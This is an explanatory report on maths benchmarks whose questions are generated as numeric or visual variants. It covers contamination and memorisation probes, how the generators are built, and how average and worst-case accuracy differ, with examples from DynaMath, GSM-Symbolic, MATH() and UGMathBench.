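# Worst-case scoring on maths benchmarks that generate their own question variants

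## Why a maths test would change its own questions

A benchmark is a standard test used to compare AI models. It consists of a set of questions, the expected answers and a scoring rule. Most maths benchmarks use a fixed list of published questions. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks in which each problem is a short program that generates new versions of the question by changing its numbers, names, figures or wording.

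*DYNAMATH* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what changing a question can reveal. The team showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, the graph of f(x) = |x − a|, a V with its sharp corner at x = a. They asked whether the function is differentiable at x = 0, which means roughly whether the curve has a single well-defined slope there. Only the corner lacks one, so the answer is no when a is 0 and yes for every other a. GPT-4o got some of these graphs right, including one that it answered correctly every time the team repeated the question. On another, with the V in a slightly different place, it gave the same wrong answer in 90% of repeats. The team then tried eight more graphs with the corner away from zero, and on seven of them GPT-4o placed the corner at x = 0 and got the question wrong.

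A *seed question* is the underlying problem written as a program, and a *variant* is each concrete question the program generates, here with its own value of a and its own graph. GPT-4o's results across the variants have at least two possible explanations. One is that it may be recalling a memorised answer. The textbook example of a function with no slope at a point is |x| at zero, and a model that recalls "not differentiable, because of the corner" will be right when a is 0 and wrong otherwise. Zou and colleagues lean towards this explanation. When they prompted GPT-4o to study the image and not rely on memorised answers, it still answered that the shifted function was not differentiable at zero. But a model that reads graphs badly could make the same mistake without recalling anything. When the team sorted the failures of a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misread figures were the largest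 group, at 33.1%.

### Fixed lists and leaked answers

GSM8K and MATH are two fixed lists of questions that come up constantly in this field. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all grade-school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. MATH has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions. Both are scored in much the same way. A program extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with the answer key, usually ignoring the working. Accuracy is the share of questions where the two answers match.

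Marking only the final answer is a reasonable shortcut for human examinees, because someone who writes down the right number has probably taken the right steps. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, argue that this shortcut fails for language models, whose training text may already contain the question. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, also object that a fixed list of questions yields a single score, which cannot show how a model behaves when the conditions of a problem change.

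Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count both exact and reworded copies, though they note a debate about whether reworded ones should count. Developers can search their data for exact copies and delete them, but such a search misses paraphrases and can miss text generated by an older, contaminated model. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination this way, because many companies keep their training data private.

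*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has memorised benchmark questions by giving it the start of a question and letting it continue. One MATH question asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only the opening words, which stop well before 2²⁴ appears. It produced the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of about the same size, produced a different question. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6%. On a set of problems published in May 2025, after the model came out, the two figures were 0% and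 2%.

Such probes can raise false alarms. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested them on seven open models and found many false alarms when only a few words were missing, since a model can easily complete a competition question that ends with "Find m + n" without having seen it. With 40% of the text missing, however, exact matching raised no false alarms on 60 recent competition problems, and a signal specific to the Qwen2.5 models remained after comparison with other model families. The probes can also miss earlier exposure. Two models that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no verbatim recall, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions.

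A cruder sign of memorisation is a model repeating an error in the answer key. Srivastava and colleagues cite the MATH problem √(3x + 6) = x + 2, where the key gives only 1 although −2 is also a solution. Some models' outputs matched flawed keys like this one, and the matches disappeared once the team corrected and varied the problems. A model can also miss −2 through an ordinary mistake, so a single match is weak evidence of memorisation.

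The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately contaminated the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored near zero, while those trained on about 100 copies scored almost perfectly. When the researchers reworded the questions, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than that of models with no contamination. These models are far smaller than any in commercial use, and a large model may recall an answer and also be able to work it out. But the experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly without any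 mathematical ability.

### Questions that a program prints

Benchmark builders can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot study the errors. They can write new questions every few months, but this takes a lot of labour. They can also generate variants that keep each problem but change surface details such as the numbers, as teachers have long done. The online homework system at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology randomises most of its problems so that students cannot copy each other's answers. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned 5,062 of that system's problems into a benchmark with three versions of each.

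A *memorised answer* is one that a model recalls from training instead of working out from the question as posed. It ought to fail when the numbers change, as an answer copied from a neighbour would, because the correct result is different. Many seed questions start from a problem in an existing benchmark. That published problem, with its fixed wording and numbers, is the *original question*.

In February 2024, Srivastava and colleagues at the company Consequent AI released MATH(), a set of 2,060 MATH problems rewritten as code. In October, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. DynaMath extended the idea to questions with figures in November, and UGMathBench followed in January 2025. In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez re-tested 20 of the GSM-Symbolic models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*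 and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The same month, in *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues searched for variants that a model fails instead of drawing them at random. In September, in *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested newer open models on reworded and renumbered competition problems. Two released Qwen3 models solved most of the problems in all three paraphrases, given 16 tries at each.

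### From a failed variant to a missing method

Generated benchmarks guard against leaks, but their builders usually also want to infer whether a model has a *general method*, a solution procedure that gives the right answer for every permitted set of values. For |x − a|, the method is to find the corner, then check whether it lies at x = 0. These steps are the same for every value of a the program might draw. A model that has the method should therefore solve every variant, and failure on some of them suggests that it lacks the method.

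Most of the papers say, in some form, that a model that can reason through a problem should also solve its variants. Srivastava and colleagues expect a model that reasons properly to do equally well on the original question and every variant. Xu and colleagues base their main score on the premise that a model that can solve a problem by reasoning can solve all its versions. Mondorf and colleagues hold that a model that can solve a problem should not fail because a name or number has changed. Teachers rely on the same idea. A pupil who can add 17 and 25 but not 18 and 25 has probably memorised the first answer.

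People who know the right method can still get some variants of a question wrong. Xu and colleagues checked students' results on 100 homework problems and found that the average was 56.5% on the first attempt and 96.1% on the last. Some of those students will have learnt the method between attempts, but others presumably knew it from the start and made a mistake such as dropping a sign.

The argument also assumes that the variants are equally hard, but new numbers can make the arithmetic much harder. Srivastava and colleagues concede that their programs occasionally produced numbers of ten digits or more, and Długosz and colleagues found that the GSM-Symbolic variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. The program must also compute the right answer for every variant, or the benchmark will mark correct work as wrong. If a question includes a figure, the model has to read it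 correctly before it can apply any method. GPT-4o might have known what to do with the corner of a V but misread where the corner was.

Success on every variant does not prove that a model knows the method, either. Srivastava and colleagues treat correct answers to the original question and three rewritten versions as strong evidence of reasoning. But they acknowledge that some of their rewritten problems may vary so little that a model could solve them by matching them to the published original.

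### Two differences that are easy to confuse

A model can do worse on variants in two distinct senses, and a given model may show either without the other.

The *original-to-variant drop* is a model's accuracy on the original published questions minus its *average accuracy*, the share of all variants of those questions that it answers correctly. Leaked answers should increase this drop, since they help with the published questions but mostly not with the variants.

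The *average-to-worst gap* is calculated only from the variants, not the original questions. It is the model's average accuracy minus its *worst-case accuracy*, which is the share of seed questions the model answers correctly in every variant tried. The gap reflects inconsistency, where a model solves a problem with some numbers but misses it with others.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 seed questions with ten variants each, and two models both get 90 of the seed questions right. Model A solves all ten variants of 60 seed questions and no variants of the other 40. Model B solves nine of the ten variants of every seed question.

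| | Original questions | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Original-to-variant drop | Average-to-worst gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0 points | 90 points |

Model A looks like a model with leaked answers. It loses a third of its successes on the published list when the numbers change, but it still solves the rest consistently. Model B shows no sign of a leak, yet it fails at least one version of every seed question. The table doesn't show whether it lacks the methods or has them and slips one time in ten.

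GPT-4o's trouble with |x − a| is an example of the average-to-worst gap, since it is a difference between variants. Memorisation could still be the cause, because an answer recalled from the textbook case is correct for the variant where a is 0. A memorised answer can therefore widen either gap, so neither gap is enough to establish the cause.

Papers on these benchmarks measure different gaps, sometimes under the same name. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the variants, while Zou and colleagues compare average with worst-case accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues use "reasoning gap" for the percentage fall from accuracy on the original questions to the share of problems that a model gets right in the original and every variant, which combines both differences. Xu and colleagues use the same term for average accuracy minus the share of problems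 that a model gets right in all three versions, which is only the average-to-worst gap. The "reasoning gap" figures in these two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

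## How a problem becomes a program that prints variants

Both the original-to-variant drop and the average-to-worst gap depend on which variants a benchmark contains. People decide this when they write a *generator* for each seed question. Each time this program runs, it picks new values within limits its author chose, puts them into the question text and computes the right answer from them. If the question has a figure, the generator usually draws that too.

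Srivastava and colleagues wrote the generators for MATH() by hand. For each one, they had to decide what could change and within which limits, then turn the published solution into code that works for every permitted value.

### The two E's in SIXTEEN

One MATH problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not adjacent after a random shuffle of the letters. The published solution counts arrangements of the whole word, but it is easier to look only at where the E's land. A word of n letters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and the shuffle is equally likely to put the E's in any of them. In n − 1 of those pairs, the positions are neighbours. Therefore

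P(not adjacent) = 1 − (n − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = 1 − 2/n = (n − 2)/n.

For SIXTEEN, n is 7 and the answer is 5/7. The answer doesn't depend on which letters accompany the two Es, so a generator can replace those letters with anything except another E.

The MATH() generator picks a length from 6 to 16, picks a place for the pair EE and fills the remaining places with random capitals. To get the answer, it subtracts 2 from the length, divides by the length and simplifies the fraction. In shortened wording, two runs might print:

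- Shuffle the letters of QTEEMZKB. How likely are the two E's to end up apart? Answer: 6/8, or 3/4.
- Shuffle the letters of RHVEEWPQLDK. How likely are the two E's to end up apart? Answer: 9/11.

The generator can print an enormous number of different words, but they come in only 11 lengths, so there are only 11 possible answers. If it picks all lengths equally often, one variant in 11 has seven letters, and a model that recalls the published answer, 5/7, will get that variant right. The variants also add the small task of counting the letters in an unfamiliar string. GPT-4 solved the original question and one of the three variants the team tried.

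To build a complete test, the team runs every generator from a fixed starting point determined by a month, such as December 2023, and the text of the original question. The same starting point always gives the same variants. The team publishes these variants but keeps the generators private, so outsiders cannot print new ones.

### A spinner problem that gets harder

Another MATH problem has two spinners, one numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A player spins both and multiplies the results, and the task is to find the probability that the product is an even two-digit number. Seven of the 20 equally likely pairs give such a product, so the answer is 7/20.

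The generator for this problem changes the numbers on the spinners and the number of digits the product should have, which can be two, four, six, eight or ten. In the ten-digit version, most of the numbers on the spinners have five digits, and the solver may have to work out that 20,318 × 48,771 is 990,929,178, which has only nine digits and so does not count. The solver still goes through the pairs and checks each product, but few people could do this version without a calculator, whereas a pupil could do the original in their head.

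The code is also faulty because it can add up to five extra numbers to the first spinner while the text still describes four equal sections. The program includes the extra numbers when it computes the answer, so a solver who follows the text may get a different result.

GPT-4 solved the original spinner problem but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, as the team had told it to do when it did not know the answer. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not really solved the original either. That conclusion seems hasty for this generator, because a model with a sound method might also reply "NO SOLUTION" when a variant requires 20 or more products of long numbers or gives a contradictory description of the spinner.

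### Limits that keep variants alike

The generators of GSM-Symbolic have tighter limits. Mondorf and colleagues print one of its *templates*, which consists of a question with slots, the values allowed in each slot and a worked solution. In this one, a cook peels N1 shrimps a minute and sautés N2 of them in T minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté a given total? The time in minutes is

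total/N1 + (total/N2) × T.

The cook peels N1 shrimps a minute, where N1 is between 4 and 15 to keep the speed believable. She sautés N2 shrimps in T minutes, where N2 is a multiple of 5 from 20 to 50 and T is from 5 to 20. The total is a multiple of 10 from 60 to 200, and both N1 and N2 must divide it exactly. In one permitted variant, the cook peels 12 shrimps a minute, sautés 45 in 8 minutes and has 180 to prepare. Peeling takes 15 minutes and cooking takes four batches of 8 minutes, so she needs 47 minutes in all. The template can also change the cook's name and replace the shrimps with onions or clams.

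The ranges allow 1,260 combinations of N1, N2 and total, but only 131 satisfy both divisibility rules, and totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 never appear. Each of the 131 can be paired with 16 possible cooking times, which gives 2,096 sets of numbers.

These rules keep the arithmetic simple and the answer correct. Without them, the cook could have 110 shrimps and sauté 45 at a time. The formula would then give 2.44 batches, but a real cook would have to heat the pan three times. With the rules in place, every variant takes two divisions, one multiplication and one addition, all in whole numbers. The variants still differ in difficulty, since the answers range from 14 to 250 minutes.

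Sometimes the limits on one value have to depend on another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RV-Bench, a benchmark built from MATH problems and from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. One of its generators starts from a problem about the probability that two dice add up to 4. It can use two, three or four dice, and adjusts the range of the target sum to match, because three dice can never add up to 2.

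Hong and colleagues also set rules for difficulty. Their annotators could turn a value that strongly affects difficulty into a constant, and they used narrower ranges for harder problems. Such rules leave a lot to judgement, as the dice generator shows. Two dice can make 4 in three ways, which are easy to list, but four dice make 14 in 146 of their 1,296 possible rolls, and the solver needs a systematic method to count them.

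A new value can even turn one problem into another. Mondorf and colleagues found this in EngTrace, a set of engineering templates. In one template, a single setting determined whether the question was about the largest load a rod could take or how far the rod would stretch. They split such templates so that all variants of each one had the same solution steps.

### DynaMath and its figures

Changing a question with a figure takes more work, because the program has to draw a new picture that matches the new values. Zou and colleagues wrote 501 programs for DynaMath. Of these, 470 draw a new figure for each variant, and the other 31 change only the text.

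The team took 227 seed questions from existing collections, including 107 from MathVista, a benchmark of maths questions with images. They found another 236 on public web pages and wrote 38 themselves. More than half of the seed questions are at high-school level and about a third are at undergraduate level. Science and engineering students wrote down how they would solve each question, and these notes were the starting point for the programs.

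Zou and colleagues list seven kinds of variation. A program may change:

- numbers, such as the entries of a matrix
- the shapes, angles or positions in a geometric figure
- the type of function, for example from linear to quadratic
- the colours of curves or objects
- mathematical symbols, such as the sign for an operation
- the structure of a graph, in the sense of a network of points and links
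- everyday details, such as the dates in a calendar or the cards in a hand of poker.

Each seed question uses only one of these kinds of variation. A new colour leaves the mathematics unchanged, but replacing a straight line with a parabola, or a plus sign with a multiplication sign, may change the steps needed to solve the problem. Two variants of a DynaMath seed question can therefore differ more than two variants of the shrimp problem.

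The number of possible variants also differs greatly between seed questions. About 7%, or some 35 questions, have ten or fewer, a further 30.5% have between 10 and 100, and 17.4% have more than a million. The team tested ten randomly drawn variants of each seed question. If a question has ten or fewer variants, ten draws will either include them all or repeat some. But ten is a tiny sample of a million, so the model may well fail on variants that were not tested.

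### Homework problems that already had generators

Xu and colleagues did not need to write generators for UGMathBench because their university's homework system already stored every problem as a program. The system runs on WeBWorK, an open-source platform to which teachers at many institutions contribute problems. Those teachers had a reason to keep the versions of each problem alike, since students in the same class would receive different ones.

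One of these programs asks students to integrate x²ᵃ⁻¹ cos(xᵃ). It draws a whole number a from 2 to 10 and then sets the first exponent to 2a − 1, so that one student might get x⁵ cos(x³) and another x⁷ cos(x⁴). The substitution u = xᵃ turns every version into the integral of u cos u, divided by a. Integration by parts then gives

(1/a)[xᵃ sin(xᵃ) + cos(xᵃ)] + C.

If the program drew the two exponents separately, it could print x⁴ cos(x³), whose integral has no formula in terms of ordinary functions. Linking the exponents keeps the problem solvable and the method the same in all nine versions.

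The team's own work was mostly selecting and cleaning problems. They left out problems with images or without random versions, converted the rest from web pages into plain text and compared the results with the originals by hand. They then used a language model from OpenAI to measure how similar the problems were and removed near-duplicates, which cut the collection from 14,444 problems to 5,062. Algebra shrank from 4,663 problems to 583. The final set covers 16 subjects, from arithmetic to abstract algebra.

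### Letting a model write the first draft

Few benchmark builders have a homework system to draw on, and writing hundreds of generators by hand is slow. For *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft the generators for GSM8K's test questions. In one question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the solver must find the total. The model replaced the 2 with a slot and wrote a function that adds the blue fibre to half its amount. Human experts then checked that the value, slot and function matched, and that the function returned the known answer, 3, for the original value. If a draft failed, the model wrote another.

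Testing the function on the original value catches only some mistakes. A function that added 1 to the amount of blue fibre would also return 3 for the original question but would be wrong for every other value. People therefore had to read the functions as well, and they corrected 15% of them.

The ranges needed even more attention. For the blue fibre, the model suggested any whole number from 1 to 100. An odd number would leave half a bolt of white fibre, so the reviewers allowed only even ones. Across the benchmark, they changed about 60% of the model's proposed ranges.

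A range of values can pass review and still make the arithmetic much harder. In one GSM8K question, a girl gets $5 a day, spends some of it on four lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the rest, every day for five days. In a VarBench variant, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at 52 cents each and does this for 76 days. The last step changes from 4 × 5 to 65.4 × 76.

Qian and colleagues call manual checking a major drawback of their approach. Still, with the model's drafts they could cover all 1,319 GSM8K test questions in VarBench, while GSM-Symbolic has hand-written templates for 100. Hong and colleagues also started from model-written code, which they estimate saved about 15 minutes per problem, but they did not trust it enough to automate the whole process. Zou and colleagues suggest that models could draft generators for questions with figures too, though people would still have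 to check the drawings.

| Benchmark | Seed questions | Who wrote the generators | Variants tested per seed question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH() | 2,060 | The research team | 3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 | The research team | 50 |
| VarBench (GSM8K part) | 1,319 | A language model, with human corrections | 5 |
| DynaMath | 501 | The research team, from students' notes | 10 |
| UGMathBench | 5,062 | Teachers, for homework | 3 |
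| RV-Bench | 230 | Human annotators, from a model's drafts | 5 |

### Problems that will not vary

Some problems can't be varied. An exercise to expand (a + b)² is already as general as it can be, and other problems work only with their own particular numbers. Srivastava and colleagues kept such problems in MATH() with the same question every time. GPT-4 solved 541 problems in the original and all three later sets, but 239 of these never changed, so a memorised answer to any of them would have been right every time.

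Other teams drop these problems. Xu and colleagues excluded homework without random versions, and Hong and colleagues removed any problem that they could not generalise. Hong's team sampled 500 problems and ended up with 230 generators, but they discarded some problems for other reasons, such as having little to do with mathematics.

Dropping the fixed problems makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also narrows the test. Most of the remaining problems can be solved by a single routine that works for many values, because the author has to write that routine as code. Problems that depend on a special property of one number, or on an observation that works only once, are more likely to be dropped. Such a benchmark can show how consistently a model applies a routine, but it provides less evidence about how the model handles problems for which no routine exists.

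Zou and colleagues also removed DynaMath seed questions whose images were too complex for a program to draw. They acknowledge that DynaMath is easier than MATH-V, a benchmark of competition problems with images, because very hard questions take so much work to convert into programs.

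## How worst-case accuracy is computed and what models scored

Each seed question in a benchmark has several variants. Average accuracy is the share of all variants that a model answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of seed questions for which the model answers every variant correctly.

### Two scores from one grid

Suppose there are N seed questions with M variants each. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gives the right answer to variant j of seed question i, and 0 if it doesn't. Zou and colleagues define the two scores for DynaMath as

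average accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(1/M) × Σⱼ xᵢⱼ]

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ [minⱼ xᵢⱼ]

where Σ stands for a sum and min for the smallest value. The first formula takes the share of variants that the model solves for each seed question and averages these shares over all seed questions. The second takes the lowest mark in each row instead. Because every mark is 0 or 1, the lowest mark is 1 only if the model solves all M variants.

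Here are the answers of two imaginary models to five variants of each of five seed questions. Model P can solve four of the seed questions but cannot solve the fifth. Model Q gets one variant of each seed question wrong.

| Seed question | Model P, variants 1 to 5 | P: all right? | Model Q, variants 1 to 5 | Q: all right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | yes | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | no |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | yes | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | no |
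| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | yes | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | no |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | yes | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | no |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | no | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | no |

Both models get 20 of the 25 variants right, so both have an average accuracy of 80%. P's worst-case accuracy is also 80%, because four of its five rows have no mistakes. Q has a mistake in every row, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

An ordinary benchmark would give both models the same score. It has one fixed version of each question, like a single column of the grid, and both models get four out of five in every column.

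P and Q each give five wrong answers. P's are all in one row, so it fails one seed question, while Q's are in five different rows, so it fails all five. These are the fewest and the most seed questions a model can fail with five wrong answers. If a model's average accuracy is A and each seed question has M variants, its worst-case accuracy is at most A and at least 1 − M(1 − A), or 0 if that is negative. The lower limit applies when no two wrong answers share a row. With five variants and an average of 80%, the limits are 0% and 80%. With ten variants, a model that averages 95% could have a worst-case accuracy of only 50%.

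Worst-case accuracy also gives much less credit for guessing. One DynaMath seed question shows a network of points and lines and asks whether it is connected, yes or no. A model that guesses at random would average 50% on its variants but have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. This matters because about 35% of DynaMath's seed questions are multiple choice. However, a model that always answers "yes" still gets full credit if all ten networks are connected.

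### Why scores with three and ten variants differ

Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same as testers add variants, because a new variant can add a mistake to a question the model had always answered correctly but can't undo an earlier mistake. Average accuracy is as likely to rise as to fall when testers add another randomly drawn variant.

A formula from a different kind of test shows the size of the effect. *τ-bench* (2024) measures how reliably AI agents handle customer-service tasks, such as returning an order. It runs the same task several times and asks how likely an agent is to succeed in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is

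C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In other words, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, one looks at every possible set of k attempts from the record and takes the share of sets with no failure. The attempts in τ-bench are repeats of one task, but the same counting works for variants that a generator has drawn at random.

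Suppose a model solves nine of the ten variants of a seed question. Under worst-case scoring, it gets no credit for that question. If it were tested on only three of the ten variants, chosen at random, it would have a 70% chance of full credit, because 84 of the 120 possible sets of three leave out the variant it failed.

The effect can reverse a ranking, as it can for Models A and B, the imaginary models from the start of the report. On 100 seed questions with ten variants each, Model A solved all ten variants of 60 questions and none of the variants of the other 40, while Model B solved nine of the ten variants of every question. The table below shows how they would score with fewer variants.

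| Variants used | Model A, expected worst-case accuracy | Model B, expected worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% |

B is ahead with three variants and behind with five, although neither model has changed any of its answers.

This conversion works only from more variants to fewer, because three answers per seed question don't show how the model would do on seven more. It also requires the number of right answers for each seed question, which can't be worked out from the average and worst-case scores alone. GPT-4o's DynaMath scores over ten variants, 63.7% on average and 34.7% in the worst case, are compatible with a three-variant worst-case score anywhere from about 38% to 57%. Among the seed questions where GPT-4o missed at least one variant, the score would be about 57% if it had solved nine variants of some and none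 of the rest, and about 38% if it had solved four or five variants of each.

DynaMath's worst-case scores cannot be compared with UGMathBench's, because DynaMath uses ten variants of each question and UGMathBench uses three. The two benchmarks also have different questions.

### The same score under other names

Worst-case accuracy has several names. Xu and colleagues call it "effective accuracy" in UGMathBench. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) call it "robust accuracy" in *MathConstruct*, a benchmark that asks models to construct mathematical objects. One of its problems asks for an n × n grid of numbers with certain properties, for different values of n between 6 and 15, and a program checks each grid for those properties. The model gets credit only if it succeeds in every variation tried.

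*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) calls average accuracy the "loose" score and worst-case accuracy the "strict" one. When there are several responses to each variant, the method draws one per variant at random, computes both scores, and averages the results over many such draws. This reduces the influence of any single lucky or unlucky response.

Other measures combine two scores into one figure, and they do not all capture the same difference.

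| Measure | Calculation | Difference it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynaMath: reasoning robustness | worst-case accuracy ÷ average accuracy | average-to-worst gap, as a ratio |
| UGMathBench: effective accuracy | share of problems right in all three versions | none by itself |
| UGMathBench: reasoning gap | average accuracy − effective accuracy | average-to-worst gap, in points |
| UGMathBench: robustness efficiency | reasoning gap ÷ effective accuracy | average-to-worst gap, as a ratio |
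| MATH(): functional accuracy | share of problems right in the original and all three variants | none by itself |
| MATH(): reasoning gap | percentage fall from original accuracy to functional accuracy | both differences together |

For Model P, reasoning robustness is 100% and UGMathBench's reasoning gap is zero. For Model Q, reasoning robustness is 0% and the gap is 80 points. Q's robustness efficiency is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

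Xu and colleagues describe their reasoning gap as a percentage decrease but compute it in percentage points. For OpenAI's o1-mini, they subtract an effective accuracy of 56.3% from an average of 68.0% and report a gap of 11.7. The percentage decrease is 17.2%. Their gap and MATH()'s measure different things, and they are also on different scales because MATH()'s is a percentage decrease.

Despite its name, a lower robustness efficiency is better. It can be converted to and from DynaMath's reasoning robustness, R, which is worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy. Robustness efficiency equals 1/R − 1. For o1-mini, R is 82.8%, so robustness efficiency is 20.8%.

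Whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio can change which model looks most consistent. DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat, an open model, has the smallest gap of the 23 models on UGMathBench, at 3.85 points. This means little, because the model averages only 5.8% and its gap could not have exceeded 5.8 points. Its effective accuracy is about a third of its average, and its robustness efficiency of 196.6% is the worst of all the models.

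MATH()'s measures are the hardest to interpret, because functional accuracy also requires a correct answer to the original question. For example, two models might each solve all 100 original questions. The first solves all three variants of 50 questions and none of the variants of the rest. The second also solves all three variants of 50 questions, but solves two of the three variants for each of the rest. Both have a functional accuracy of 50% and a reasoning gap of 50%. The first model's accuracy falls 50 points from the originals to the variants, with no gap between its average and worst-case accuracy on the variants. The second averages 83% on the variants, so its accuracy falls only 17 points from the originals, and its worst-case accuracy is 33 points below its average.

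Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the original, average and worst-case scores side by side. On problems from a 2024 American competition, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 91.8% on the originals, 89.0% on average over the variants and 78.1% in the worst case. Its score fell 2.8 points from the originals to the average and another 10.9 points from the average to the worst case.

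### MATH(), early 2024

Srivastava and colleagues tested 13 models that were current at the start of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They chose the 2,060 problems in MATH() to cover every MATH problem that at least one of these models solved in its original form. The remaining problems could not affect the result, because a model that fails the original gets no credit for the variants.

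Reasoning gaps ranged from 58% to 80%, with GPT-4 at the low end. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original test problems (26.0%), and it solved 541 (10.8%) in the original and all three later sets. Its reasoning gap is the fall from 1,299 to 541, which is 58%.

However, the team could not vary 239 of the 541 problems, which makes GPT-4 look more consistent than it was. If it answered the unchanged problems the same way every time, then 1,060 of the problems it originally solved did change, and it kept solving only 302 of those, a fall of about 72%.

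The team rated GPT-4's success as unsurprising on 224 of the 302 problems, moderately surprising on 63 and very surprising on 15. Simple calculation was by far the most common type. The open models did much worse, solving between 1.9% and 12.3% of the originals, and between 0.5% and 4.3% of problems in all four forms.

The team's prompts probably explain part of these results. They showed each model a few example questions with answers and did not ask it to reason step by step. This severely handicaps models on competition problems, and new numbers can make it worse because the model has to do harder arithmetic without writing anything down. Claude 2.1 and the models from the French company Mistral tended to write out their steps anyway, which the scoring program handled badly. Srivastava and colleagues say that better prompts would probably reduce the gaps. For comparison, Xu and colleagues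 report that o1-mini, a model from September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, scored about 90% on MATH.

The team also calculated the gap with one and two sets of variants instead of three. It was close to its final value with one set, rose slightly with two and was almost stable at three. With only one variant per problem, average and worst-case accuracy are the same, so most of MATH()'s gap must come from the difference in accuracy between the original questions and the first set of variants.

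The reasoning gap is still not a clean measure of the drop in accuracy from originals to variants. It counts questions that a model solves in their original form but fails as variants, and ignores those it fails in their original form but solves as variants. If a model solves half of the originals and half of the variants, but not exactly the same questions, it has a reasoning gap even though its accuracy hasn't dropped.

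### DynaMath, November 2024

Zou and colleagues tested 14 models on 5,010 variants, ten for each of the 501 seed questions. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Each model wrote a full solution followed by a short answer, and a program compared the short answer with the generator's. The table shows results for six of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, when prompted without worked examples.

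| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Gap in points | Worst-case ÷ average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 29.5 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 29.0 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 33.6 | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 26.8 | 51% |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 29.4 | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 14.8 | 11% |

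No model solved all ten variants for as many as 36% of the seed questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly led GPT-4o, solving all ten variants of 177 seed questions to GPT-4o's 174.

GPT-4o failed at least one variant of each of the other 327 seed questions, but the two scores together imply that it still answered about 44% of those questions' variants correctly. It therefore falls between Model P, which is either always right or always wrong, and Model Q, which nearly always succeeds. Some of these mixed results could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues examined this through *repetition consistency*, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the identical question again.

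The two scores can also rank models differently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is more than five points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B in average accuracy but slightly behind it in worst-case accuracy. A user who needs a type of problem solved every time would therefore have a small reason to prefer Qwen, even though Gemini gets more answers right overall.

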